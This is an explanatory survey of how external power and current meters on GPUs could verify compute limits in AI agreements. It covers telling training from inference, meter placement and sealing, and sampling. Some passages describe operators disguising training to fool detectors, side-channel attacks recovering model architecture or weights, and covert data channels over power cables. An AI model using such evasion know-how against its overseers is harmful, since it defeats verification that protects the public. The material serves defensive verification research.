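# Power metering of existing AI chips: telling training from inference and estimating compute

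## What a power meter would be asked to verify

Power metering of AI chips is a proposed method for checking what a data centre computes by measuring the electricity its processors draw. It is one approach to compute verification, which aims to let one party, typically a government or an international body, confirm that another is keeping to agreed limits on AI development. The operator runs the chips and controls their software, and may want to hide some of the work. A verifier who cannot alter the chips and does not trust their owner can still put a meter on the supply cable. Different computations draw power in different patterns, so the verifier would hope to learn from the readings what kind of work the chips did and how much of it.

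### Training, inference and FLOP thresholds

Accelerators are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100 and H200, and AI companies link them by the thousand. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A large language model has billions of them. The chips run the model on a batch of data, compute how each weight should change to reduce the error, update the weights, and repeat this for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as a reply to a user's question, without changing the weights. Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give this as the reason large training runs are hard to distinguish from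 other AI work at the chip.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total FLOP it uses. A FLOP threshold is a rule that applies only to runs above a chosen total. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed monitoring proposal, gives figures that illustrate the scale. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 at a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so ten of them could have trained GPT-3 in a year. A run of just under 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 314 H100s for a year. In general, a run of *H* operations on chips that each perform *a* operations a day needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips to finish in *T* days.

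"At least" is needed because real runs never hold the peak rate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says chips reach anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of peak, depending on the work, the hardware and the implementation. A verifier can count chips and hours, but the rate at which the chips worked is much harder to determine.

An agreement might restrict training but not inference because, Shavit argues, training creates the dangerous model and currently takes a large, conspicuous stock of chips. Once the weights exist, anyone who holds them can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, so control has to come earlier. Scher and Thiergart add the practical reason that, although an operator could prove its chips are not training by switching them off, AI systems may by then be supporting critical services or producing substantial economic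 value. Everyone would lose less under an agreement that let inference continue. Scher and Thiergart could also point to the EU's AI Act and the United States' Executive Order 14110, which were both in force when they wrote and took the size of training runs into account.

Training compute is a poor proxy for danger. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, and distributed training techniques let several small data centres act as one large one. Developers may also come to spend most of their compute on inference that generates synthetic data, and only a small share on weight updates. Finding that a chip ran only inference would then be much weaker evidence than it appears that the chip was not helping to train a model.

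### What kind, and how much

An operator might declare that a hall of 10,000 H100s is serving inference. If the agreement bans training there, the verifier mainly needs to recognise training when it occurs. But if training is allowed up to 10²⁵ FLOP, recognising it doesn't show whether the operator has exceeded the limit, so the verifier needs a count of operations or at least an upper bound on them.

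The amount of compute matters even in the inference-only hall, because a detector may miss training that fills the gaps between user requests. At peak rate, 5% of that hall's capacity is about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP a day, enough to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in under eight months, or in a little over three weeks if the hall had 100,000 chips. A 5% error would be respectable in most kinds of metering, but here it could leave room for a forbidden training run.

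Baker and colleagues call the attempt to close this gap "compute accounting". The verifier estimates the total computation the chips performed and subtracts the declared work it has confirmed. The operator passes if the unexplained remainder is too small to contain a violation. Telling training from inference can help with this accounting, because any chip-hour shown to have gone to inference did not go to training.

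### Why the chips already in use matter

In principle, the chip itself could supply the evidence. NVIDIA's accelerators already report their power, temperature, clock speed and other readings through a software interface, NVML, and collecting these readings costs almost nothing. But Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that software under the operator's control reads the counters. That software could report made-up values, or replay a recording of permitted work while something else runs, and better analysis would not help against such a forgery.

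Chips with tamper-resistant reporting would solve this, but they would have to replace the ones already installed. Shavit noted that by 2023 makers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the security features his scheme required and perhaps could not be retrofitted. Baker and colleagues also doubt that the security features in current and next-generation chips will withstand attack. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken leading companies' hardware protections, and a flaw in the silicon usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. NVIDIA shipped about four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, by one estimate, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

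Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. They estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for those chips to make up most of the stock. External meters avoid the redesign but would still be hard to deploy. Baker and colleagues think small error margins might require a sensor on every data-centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. Using one per server rack would be far cheaper but less precise.

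### Who controls what

Experiments on metering assume that the verifier controls the meter and the operator controls the software on the GPU. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier owns the current probe, which the operator cannot touch, and receives both its recording and the operator's declaration of work. Gargiulo and Kulp assume much the same. The operator therefore cannot invent readings, but it can still influence them through its choice of program. To evade detection, it would disguise training by slowing it, breaking it up or mixing it with other work until its power draw resembles that of a permitted workload.

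Shavit describes a "covert adversary", who gains from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Scher and Thiergart have in mind states that have money to spend on cheating and could accept a disguise that makes training 20% slower. Experiments so far have tested less determined operators. Kimpson tests several disguises, but not an operator who tunes them against the verifier's detector. High detection rates against a fixed list of disguises are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that metering would detect the determined cheating that treaty designers worry about.

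Something also has to ensure that nobody tampers with the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a deployed probe to need its own regulation, mechanisms that guarantee its readings, physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. The operator has reason to distrust the probe too, since a foreign device inside a data centre could be used for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, keep the devices off the internet, and let the operator scan them for additions and take a random sample apart.

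### From firmware logs to analogue sensors

In Shavit's scheme, firmware would interrupt each chip at random moments and save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, and inspectors would sample chips and check that the fingerprints and transcripts matched. A register of chip owners would guard against secret stockpiles. But AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit acknowledged that he saw no straightforward way to tell whether a given chip was training a neural network. Until somebody found one, some chips would have to go unmonitored.

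Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2024, considered power draw as one of several outside measurements that might fill such a gap. They liked its privacy, since a power reading does not require anyone to see the operator's code or model. But they had little faith in the simple version, which would tell training from inference by how busy the chips are on average. If training keeps a chip 40% busy and inference 20%, an operator can throttle training to 20%. The run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a state might well accept.

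Scher and Thiergart's remedy was to let inspectors see the code for a short time. While inspectors confirm that the chips are running, for instance, inference on a particular model, they record the power draw. After that, the verifier monitors only the power and checks whether it stays close to the recording. An operator hiding training would then have to imitate the power draw of that specific workload, rather than that of any workload other than training. Scher and Thiergart rated the idea highly feasible within two years, but conceded that nobody knew how stable such recordings would be over time, and that earlier successful methods for recognising workloads on supercomputers had not been tested against an adversary.

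Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper of July 2025, gave analogue sensors a more formal place and a different main task. They describe six layers of verification, largely independent of one another:

- security features inside the AI chips
- taps on the network traffic between chips
- analogue sensors outside the chips, measuring power use among other things
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews of personnel
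- national intelligence activities

They list classifying work as training or inference only as a supplement, because it is too coarse for rules that forbid some kinds of development or deployment and allow others. They want to use the sensors for compute accounting, and they sketch three ways to do it. The verifier can count the hours chips were active and compare them with the hours an efficient operator would have needed for the declared work. It can convert measured power into an estimate of operations. Or it can check in detail that the physical trace matches what the declared work should produce.

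Even then the meter covers only part of its own layer. It helps show that the chips in known data centres were not doing large amounts of undeclared work. Trusted computers would check whether the declarations are true by re-running samples of the declared work, and tracking chips from the factory onwards would expose a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues also expect outside measurement to stay imprecise, and think it fits best where a relatively small undeclared fraction would not be a major concern, probably in the early years of an agreement.

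Published work on these meters consists of plans and experiments. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing suitable sensors as an open task, along with tamper-proof enclosures and pilot programmes, and Kimpson writes about what agreements on AI compute "will need". Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and comes from single GPUs or from simulation. Gargiulo and Kulp measured one H200 at a research hosting service, as did Kimpson. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter can detect synchronous training, in which many chips work in step, hidden inside declared inference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether power draw can constrain the amount of covert compute.

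### Detections, false alarms and two kinds of test

A detector usually classifies windows, which are stretches of recording that often last five seconds. A true detection occurs when the detector flags a window in which training took place, and the detection rate is the share of such windows that it flags.

A false alarm is a flag on permitted work, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted windows that are flagged. At a 1% rate, a chip doing only permitted work, measured in five-second windows, would produce about seven false flags an hour from its 720 windows, and 10,000 such chips would produce about 72,000. Inspectors could not follow up each one, so a usable system has to require more than one flagged window before anyone acts.

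A classifier learns from labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work, which the verifier typically runs on its own chips, and then labels each window of the operator's power readings as one or the other. It has to work on the operator's chips as well as the verifier's, and it learns only the disguises that the verifier included in the examples.

A signature check learns only from recordings of the declared work and flags whatever differs from them, so the verifier needs no examples of training or evasion. But if the recordings leave out a declared workload, the check can flag honest work, and if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the check can learn to treat training as normal.

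## Meters and current probes: where they attach, how they are sealed and what they reveal

Electricity reaches an AI chip in stages. The grid delivers alternating current (AC) to the building, distribution units pass it on to the racks, and power supplies convert it to direct current (DC) at a lower voltage. Regulators next to the chip then lower the voltage to around one volt. A verifier could attach a meter at almost any point on this path. Meters closer to the chip record more detail, but the closest ones have to sit inside the operator's servers.

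### From the building feed to the rack

Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre. These meters multiply voltage by current many times in each mains cycle and typically report an average over seconds or minutes. The reading includes ordinary processors, network switches and cooling plant as well as AI chips, so the verifier has to estimate what everything else used and subtract it. If a building draws 12 megawatts and the estimate is off by 1% of that total, the error is 120 kilowatts, enough to run about 170 H100s at 700 watts each. A building meter also adds together the power fluctuations of every chip, so only work that many chips do in sync is likely to be detectable.

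At the rack, the verifier can clip a current transformer, a hinged magnetic ring with a coil wound on it, around each supply cable. The alternating current in the cable induces a proportional current in the coil. This avoids cutting the cable, but the meter still needs a voltage connection to calculate power. Baker and colleagues suggest putting ordinary electricity meters on the distribution unit that feeds each server, mainly to count the hours the server's chips were active.

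The number of chips that share a rack meter depends on the rack's design. An NVIDIA NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 GPUs. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a 2026 survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that a group of eight such racks has 64 power cables, or eight per rack. A verifier would have to meter all eight of a rack's cables, because power supplies that share a load can draw more power from one cable and less from another.

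Those power supplies contain capacitors that store charge and smooth out rapid changes in demand. A rack meter therefore records a smoothed version of a chip's short bursts of activity, however fast it samples. Average power is much easier to measure accurately there.

### Busbars, sockets and plug-in cards

In many newer racks, the power supplies feed DC into a busbar, a thick copper bar that runs down the back of the rack. Server trays slide in and connect directly to it. A current transformer can't measure this current, because a steady current induces no voltage in its coil, so the verifier needs a sensor that responds to DC.

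A shunt is a small, precisely known resistance in the current's path. The voltage across it equals the current times the resistance. If a rack draws 120 kilowatts at 50 volts, the bar carries 2,400 amperes, and a 10-microohm shunt would produce 24 millivolts and about 58 watts of heat. Installing a shunt means cutting into the bar. A Hall sensor avoids that by measuring the magnetic field around the conductor, usually with a piece of semiconductor in the gap of a magnetic ring. Its readings can drift with temperature, and neighbouring conductors can disturb them. Either sensor would be more informative where each tray meets the bar, since only a handful of GPUs share that connection. But there is no loose cable there, so the sensor would have to go into the tray or its connector.

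Socketed GPUs pose a similar problem. Many H100s and H200s are SXM modules, which plug into a shared baseboard, usually eight to a board, and draw power through it. A sensor on the baseboard's supply measures the combined power of all eight and the switches that link them. If one chip trained while seven served users, the training would account for roughly an eighth of the reading. To meter each module separately, the verifier would need what Baker and colleagues call interposers, extra parts between the chips and their power supplies. They expect this may require changing the server's design, with one interposer for each of thousands of chips.

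The published experiments avoided this difficulty. Gargiulo and Kulp measured an H200 NVL, as did Kimpson. This version plugs into a PCIe slot like a desktop graphics card and takes most of its power from an auxiliary cable, which a probe can clamp around in seconds. The direct evidence therefore comes from the format that is easiest to meter, while most large training clusters use socketed modules or rack-scale systems. Kimpson also notes that he did not try one probe on several GPUs at once, which is how a sensor on an SXM baseboard would work.

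### What the H200 probe records

Both experiments used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of fine wire wound on a non-magnetic core. A changing current in the cable induces a voltage in the loop proportional to how fast the current changes, and an electronic integrator sums that voltage over time to recover the current's shape. Gargiulo and Kulp put the loop around all the cable's positive conductors together but left out the return wires, whose opposite current would have cancelled almost all of the signal.

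The probe is AC-coupled, so it blocks steady current and passes frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz. A card drawing a constant 100 watts and one drawing a constant 600 watts would both give a flat line. The probe also weakens slow changes. Assuming the simplest kind of roll-off, a swing that repeats once a second would come through at about 3% of its true size. Slow rhythms can still be detected indirectly, because the fast ripple grows and shrinks with the load. Both studies therefore track an envelope, the root-mean-square current over each two-millisecond frame.

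The probe has no voltage channel, so it measures current, not power. Multiplying the current by a fixed voltage gives only an estimate of power, because the voltage varies a little with load and the operator controls the supply. The probe also misses any current that reaches the card through the PCIe slot. The PCIe standard allows up to 75 watts there, an eighth of the total for a 600-watt card.

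These gaps matter little if the verifier only wants to recognise the kind of work, since both studies' detectors ignore the absolute size of the signal. But they prevent the probe from measuring energy, and so from being used to estimate how much computation ran. A verifier who wants to do both would have to add a DC sensor and a voltage reading to the same cable, and also measure the power delivered through the slot.

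*System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* describes a bench setup at Heidelberg University's Energy-Efficient Systems and AI Lab (ESAIL) that measures the power a GPU draws through its slot as well as its cables. The lab routes every lead from the power supply through a measuring board and puts an adapter between the slot and the GPU. Adding the two readings gives the card's total power more than 400 times a second, with a nominal accuracy of about 3%. In a test on a consumer AMD card training small image-recognition networks, the energy totals differed from those of the card's own sensor by 11.7% for one network and 15.9% for another. The drawback for a verifier is that the machine has to be off while someone inserts the board, and all its power then runs through the verifier's hardware.

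ESAIL's external trace was much smoother than the card's own readings. The lab attributes this to the card's regulators and capacitors, which even out short bursts before they reach the cable, and concludes that external measurement does not resolve fine activity inside the chip. This conclusion is probably right for individual operations. But the board took 400 readings a second, so it could not have shown anything faster than 200 Hz even without the smoothing, and the coil on the H200 picked up usable detail well above 200 Hz.

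### Sampling and aliasing

A digitiser samples the coil's continuous output and turns it into a series of numbers. The highest frequency the digitiser can represent is half its sampling rate, known as the Nyquist frequency. Anything faster appears at a false lower frequency. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels seem to turn backwards on film. Engineers normally prevent it with an anti-alias filter, which removes the high frequencies before sampling.

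Gargiulo and Kulp first recorded at 100 million samples a second, found little signal above 1 MHz, and settled on about 10 million. Nearly all the signal's power was below 20 kHz, and their classifier lost only a little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold. Kimpson sampled the same kind of probe 199,808 times a second, which puts the Nyquist frequency at about 100 kHz, and used no anti-alias filter.

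To see whether this mattered, Kimpson recorded short bursts at 100 million samples a second and calculated how much high-frequency signal would fold down into his recordings. The folded signal was at most 0.32% of the variance in the recorded band during training, but it could be up to 13 times the genuine signal for an idle GPU, which draws little current. Gargiulo and Kulp found a tone at 500 kHz when their H200 was idle. At Kimpson's sampling rate, a tone at exactly 500 kHz would appear at about 99 kHz.

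Kimpson's detector uses idle recordings to set its alarm threshold. He warns that a different digitiser or an added filter could shift those recordings, though he did not test this. A verifier would be wise to specify the filter and sampling rate in the agreement, because replacing a broken meter with a slightly different model could otherwise make a chip that really is idle look suspicious.

### Can the verifier trust the meter?

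Neither H200 study sealed its probe or tested it against tampering, so the evidence on how well a sealed probe would resist it comes mostly from analogy with other inspected equipment.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks if someone opens it, and inspectors look for the marks later. A tamper-proof one would prevent opening, but Baker and colleagues consider it much harder to build. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, that seals should never be the only defence, because a state can buy copies of the equipment and practise on them in secret until an attack works. He therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards of mixed backgrounds monitor the hardware for as long as it is in use.

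The seal has to protect the coil as well as the meter box, because an intact meter will report too little current if someone moves the coil off one of the conductors. The meter will also miss any power a chip gets from somewhere other than the metered cable. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and to check metered power against the cooling equipment, the electrical installation and the heat the building gives off. Many servers have two power feeds for reliability, and both need meters even if one normally carries no current.

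Ownership of the meter is a problem because each side has reason to suspect a device that the other made. Cankaya thinks rival states will not manage to build a complex chip that both trust, so for network taps he proposes that each party process the same signal on its own hardware and compare results. A power meter could work the same way. Both sides can take apart a sensor made of a coil and a few analogue components, and the sensor's output could feed two digitisers, one from each side. If the two readings disagreed, the parties would investigate.

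The readings need protection after they leave the sensor. A meter can sign each block of data with a secret key and number the blocks, so that the verifier notices if the operator alters, drops or replays one. This proves only that the data came from the meter, so readings from a displaced coil would still carry valid signatures.

Calibration, in which both parties watch the meter measure a known load, is especially important for energy totals. Suppose 10,000 meters, one per chip, each have an error of 3%, the accuracy ESAIL quotes for its board. Independent errors would mostly cancel, leaving the total off by about 0.03%, but if bad calibration made all the meters read 3% low, the total would leave out the electricity used by 300 chips. Such a shared error would be much more useful to an operator trying to hide work, so the verifier should periodically recalibrate a random sample of meters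 against its own standard.

The building meter provides a further check. Over any period,

P(building) = sum of P(chips) + P(other equipment) + P(losses).

Losses occur mainly where power supplies convert AC to DC, and they vary with load. If the left side persistently exceeds the right side by more than the known errors, something is drawing power that the chip meters do not record. This check can't detect a diversion smaller than those errors, and it can't use the H200 probe, which doesn't provide an average power to include in the sum.

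Inspectors can check a random sample of the meters instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* has been tampered with and inspectors examine *n*, they find at least one bad meter with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that they recognise every bad meter they examine. With 300 inspections they have a 95% chance of catching tampering that affects 1% of the meters, and in a large facility the number of inspections needed hardly depends on the total number of meters. Leaving 1% undetected may still be too much, because in a data centre with 100,000 chips that is 1,000 chips, which could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in under four months at the H100's peak rate. To get the same confidence for 0.1% of the meters, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000.

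### What a power trace discloses about a model

Operators have reason to object to a good meter because its readings could expose their secrets. Attackers used power readings to extract encryption keys long before anyone proposed using such readings for AI verification. Gargiulo and Kulp cite several attacks on AI models. One of these, described in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* by Maia and colleagues (2022), used a GPU's magnetic emissions to recover the number, size and type of layers in the network it was running. Developers of frontier models often keep this architecture secret.

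Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, showed that very slow readings can be enough. They studied transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, starting with a small translation model on a laptop GPU. The GPU's power draw rose a little while the model read the input, then climbed in steps as it generated each word. Models with more layers drew more power and produced more steps. With an older type of image-recognition network, power draw stayed almost flat at about 27.5 watts.

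They then recorded the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, about seven times a second for two minutes. They made 100 such recordings per model and trained a classifier on 80% of them. On the rest, it identified the model family correctly 95% of the time for language models and 91.25% for vision models, and it identified settings such as the number of layers correctly every time. They read the GPU's own sensors through ordinary user software, as another customer renting part of the same GPU might do. When they told NVIDIA, it replied that customers with more sensitive work should have this telemetry disabled. An external meter on the same card would record a similar power signal, and there is no setting to turn it off.

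I would not conclude that a slow meter exposes the architecture of a frontier model. The attack still worked when other processes were running on the same GPU, with an accuracy above 89%, but the classifier chose among public models it had already seen, none much above three billion parameters. For an unreleased model, there would normally be no earlier recordings to compare. But a verifier who records each declared workload to recognise it later would be collecting such recordings. It could then learn which model runs on which chips, when the operator switches to a new one, and how much traffic each model gets.

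The weights and users' prompts are even more valuable. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of these attacks, distinguishes simple from differential power analysis. In simple analysis, the attacker looks for visible patterns in a power trace, such as the boundaries between layers. In differential analysis, the attacker records the power over many runs, predicts how it would vary under each guess at part of a secret value, and keeps the guess that best fits the recordings. According to the survey, this can extract weights or bits of the input.

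The recent attacks most relevant to modern AI hardware measure electromagnetic emissions instead of tapping a power cable. *Kraken* (2026) describes how to extract weights from a GPU's Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices. The attacker first maps the chip to find where to hold the probe. For measurements from further away, the paper offers only an exploratory analysis of what a language model leaks. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) aims to recover outputs and prompts by targeting the final calculation that scores each possible next token, but it does so on small devices, not data-centre GPUs.

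The current in a supply cable is the combined draw of thousands of simultaneous operations, smoothed by capacitors, so extracting individual weights from it looks much harder. Neither H200 study tried to do so. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite work that reconstructs users' text from the choice of "experts", the parts of some models that activate only for certain tokens. Before anyone installs fast meters, it is worth testing whether those choices are visible in supply current. The meter's casing is also a risk to the operator, because a box inside the server could hide an antenna close enough to the chip to pick up its emissions.

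### Limiting what leaves the building

The simplest protection is to record less. Going by the H200 results, an analogue filter that removes everything above 20 kHz would lose little that the verifier needs, and the operator can inspect a few coils and capacitors far more easily than software meant to discard data. The filter should make attacks that depend on fast signals harder. *Energon* could still distinguish one model from another with seven readings a second, so the filter would not hide everything.

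Lower bandwidth also limits deliberate leaks. A spy's software could make a chip's power draw flicker in code, and the verifier's recording would carry the message out. MIRI uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem to limit such channels:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the maximum number of bits per second, B the bandwidth in hertz and S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power. With B at 20 kHz and S/N at 10,000, the limit is about 266,000 bits a second. At that rate a model with 70 billion weights of eight bits each could leave in 24 days. A meter that takes seven readings a second has a bandwidth of 3.5 Hz, and the same theft would take about 380 years. Real channels fall well short of the limit. MIRI cites an attack that varied a processor's load and got about 1,000 bits a second through the power line, at which rate the model would need almost 18 years.

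Processing the recordings on site avoids sending them out, and their volume is a good reason to do this anyway. At Kimpson's sampling rate and 16 bits per sample, one chip produces about 35 gigabytes a day, and 10,000 chips produce 345 terabytes. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors go to the facility to read the logs of monitoring devices while the owner's staff supervise.

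Cankaya goes further with a scheme for network traffic that would also suit power traces. The operator keeps the recordings, and the verifier receives only their hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching recordings into an isolated computer on site, which analyses them and releases the result. An operator who has deleted or edited one of those recordings fails the check. The verifier can also apply a better detector to old data, which is impossible if the meter reports only a classification and deletes the trace.

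Nuclear arms control has precedents for releasing only a verdict. Cankaya cites CIVET, an inspectable system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed. TRIS does something similar on purpose-built hardware. One yes-or-no answer for every five-second window would still release 17,280 bits a day per chip, so the parties might prefer one answer per chip per day. A device could also leak a bit through a deliberate failure, so Cankaya wants an agreed limit on faults.

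The drawback is that inspectors must then rely entirely on the box that produces the verdict. If they receive an alarm but no power trace, they cannot judge whether the alarm was reasonable. If they receive no alarm, they cannot tell whether the chip is not training or the detector is faulty, unless they test the detector with known training. Cankaya also notes that after three decades of work, arms-control researchers have been unable to build mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple circuits. A detector for AI workloads would have to be either very simple or duplicated on hardware from both sides.

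### Hidden signals in the power cables

MIRI's survey describes the opposite danger, an operator who smuggles data past the verifier. If network taps cover every official connection, a cheating operator needs another way to move data in and out of the monitored servers, and the power cables are an obvious one. Power-line modems sold for home use already send several megabits a second over ordinary wiring. The operator could also use stray radio signals from memory chips, which have carried 100,000 bits a second through a concrete wall, or ultrasound, which has carried 17 million bits a second through steel.

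MIRI does not try to stop every leak. A few thousand bits a second would be useless for synchronous training across the gap, so keeping hidden channels to about that level is enough. The proposed defence has four parts:

- inspections for hidden transmitters and cables
- metal enclosures and filters that weaken any signal
- jammers that add noise the operator cannot predict
- sensors that listen for signals with no business being there

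The verifier knows its own noise and can subtract it, so the jamming does not give the operator much cover.

Power cables are among the harder things to filter because the filter has to let the mains current through. Commercial filters typically also pass signals of several kilohertz. With a 10 kHz passband and a signal as strong as the noise, each cable could carry 10,000 bits a second, and the 64 cables of an eight-rack group could carry 640,000. MIRI expects jamming in that band to reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable. Cankaya lists a filter suitable for mass production as an open problem, since today's high-grade filters are made in small numbers and mostly by hand.

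These defences could interfere with power metering. A rack meter on the grid side of a filter would lose part of the useful signal, and jamming noise on the cable would overlap with the frequencies below 20 kHz where the H200's activity shows up. The verifier could put the meter on the server side of the filter and give it the noise pattern to subtract. I know of no test that combines the two. Probes inside the server should be less affected, because the power supplies smooth out much of the noise before it reaches them.

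MIRI estimates that the parts would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the hardware's price at $4 million per rack. That is $61 to $260 for each of the 576 GPUs. The estimate comes from a three-week study that MIRI calls a work in progress. It excludes guards and inspections, and each inspection that takes apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. The design also has no power meters for the chips. Cankaya hopes to keep the whole retrofit below 10% of the hardware's price, and ideally below 1%, which is about $560 per GPU at MIRI's rack price. If shielding took $260 of that, around $300 would remain for everything else, including a sealed meter and the labour to fit it.

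## Why training and inference draw power differently

A chip's power draw depends largely on whether arithmetic or memory limits its speed. In compute-bound work, the arithmetic units are busy nearly all the time, while in memory-bound work they are idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly. An H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read only 4.8 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it can do roughly 200 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Work that does many more operations than that per byte tends to run close to the chip's power limit, and work that does far fewer usually draws less. Training and inference each include both kinds of work, but in a different order and for different lengths of time.

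### One training step

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of text and makes predictions. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, a measure of how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer update then uses the gradient to change the weights.

The forward and backward passes consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, count one multiplication for a typical layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, because the chip needs a gradient for the layer's weights and another for its inputs, which it hands on to the layer before. For a model with *N* weights and a batch of *D* tokens (word fragments), this gives

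forward ≈ 2*ND* operations, backward ≈ 4*ND* operations.

Most of Gargiulo and Kulp's H200 recordings used batches of up to 4,096 tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the forward pass takes 6.6 × 10¹³ operations, or at least 66 milliseconds on an H200, and the backward pass takes 1.3 × 10¹⁴, or at least 133 milliseconds. Both passes are compute-bound because the chip can use each two-byte weight it reads for all 4,096 tokens, which comes to about 4,000 operations per byte.

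The optimizer update is memory-bound. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. The chip reads the weight, its gradient and both averages, does about a dozen operations, and writes back the weight and the averages. If each number takes two bytes, that is 14 bytes of traffic per weight, or about one operation per byte. For 8 billion weights, the chip must move 112 gigabytes, which takes at least 23 milliseconds, during which the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

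Wang and colleagues' power traces show the forward pass as a short stretch of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one. They read the GPUs' own sensors every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to resolve a 23-millisecond update. They could still see the pauses when the operator saved a copy of the model, because computation largely stopped and power dropped to a plateau.

### What the H200 spectra show

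The current probe on the H200 is fast enough to resolve the update, which appears as a dip in the ripple on the supply cable, not in average power. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the ripple stays fairly level during the forward and backward passes and falls sharply during the update. In their recordings of disguised LoRA training, the ripple typically fell to about one-third of its usual level at the bottom of the dip.

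They also measured how each phase's signal is spread across frequencies, using 340 recordings of training and 170 of inference on 17 models. Frequencies above 20 kHz held 0.41% of the signal power in the forward pass, 0.45% in the backward pass, 1.47% in the update and 0.39% in inference. The update's signal is still weighted towards low frequencies, which helps to distinguish it from the mostly high-frequency noise of an idle chip. A plausible reason is that the update consists of long, uniform sweeps through memory, while a forward or backward pass starts and stops many separate multiplications.

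The phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz. The model's repeating layers may explain this. Gargiulo and Kulp's timings for Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, imply a forward pass of about 0.2 seconds, or 5 milliseconds per layer. The layers would then repeat at about 200 Hz in the forward pass and, with twice the arithmetic, at about 100 Hz in the backward pass. This estimate is rough, but it would mean that the two-to-one ratio in arithmetic is directly visible in the current.

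Gargiulo and Kulp's inference workload ran forward passes over batches as large as those in training and generated no text, so the near-identical figures for the forward pass and inference are less informative than they look. Their spectra show what the backward pass and the update add to a forward pass, but not how training compares with a chatbot writing replies.

### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt in one forward pass over many tokens, so this phase is compute-bound. During decode, it writes the reply one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read the weights again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the earlier text.

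Decode does about one operation per byte of weights when the chip is serving one request, and about 32 when it is serving 32, because the chip can use each weight for every request before reading the next. Even ignoring the KV cache, decode would need around 200 simultaneous requests to become compute-bound. Power typically jumps at prefill and then settles at a lower level for decode. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) shows this on an H100 that received one request every four seconds on average. Power rose sharply as each request arrived, stayed level while the model generated the reply, and fell when the reply was complete.

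However, a chip running decode can draw as much power as one used for training if it handles many requests at once. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to 253 serving runs, with a median error of 2.7%. For an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200, it gives about 500 watts with one request in progress, 610 watts with 32, and roughly the chip's 700-watt limit with 256.

The operator can also change the power level by lowering the chip's clock speed. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which clock speed made little difference to decode power, which would make sense if the chip were mostly waiting for memory. But for an H100 with several requests in progress, the formula of Wang and colleagues predicts that power above idle falls by roughly half when the clock drops from 1,980 to 1,200 MHz. The formula is based on only one such machine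 and three models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Either way, a verifier can't infer much from average power alone and has to look at how power varies over time.

That variation depends heavily on when users send requests. With sparse or bursty traffic, the chip falls back to idle between requests, and Wang and colleagues found that this made the steepest changes in power about twenty times larger. Inference power can also be periodic. If a server always has 32 requests of equal length in progress, all 32 start and finish together, and the next 32 then replace them. With 512-token replies and 5 milliseconds per token, the cycle would last about 2.6 seconds, close to the cycle of a large training run. Real users send requests of many lengths at irregular times, which mostly breaks up this pattern.

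### Thousands of chips in step

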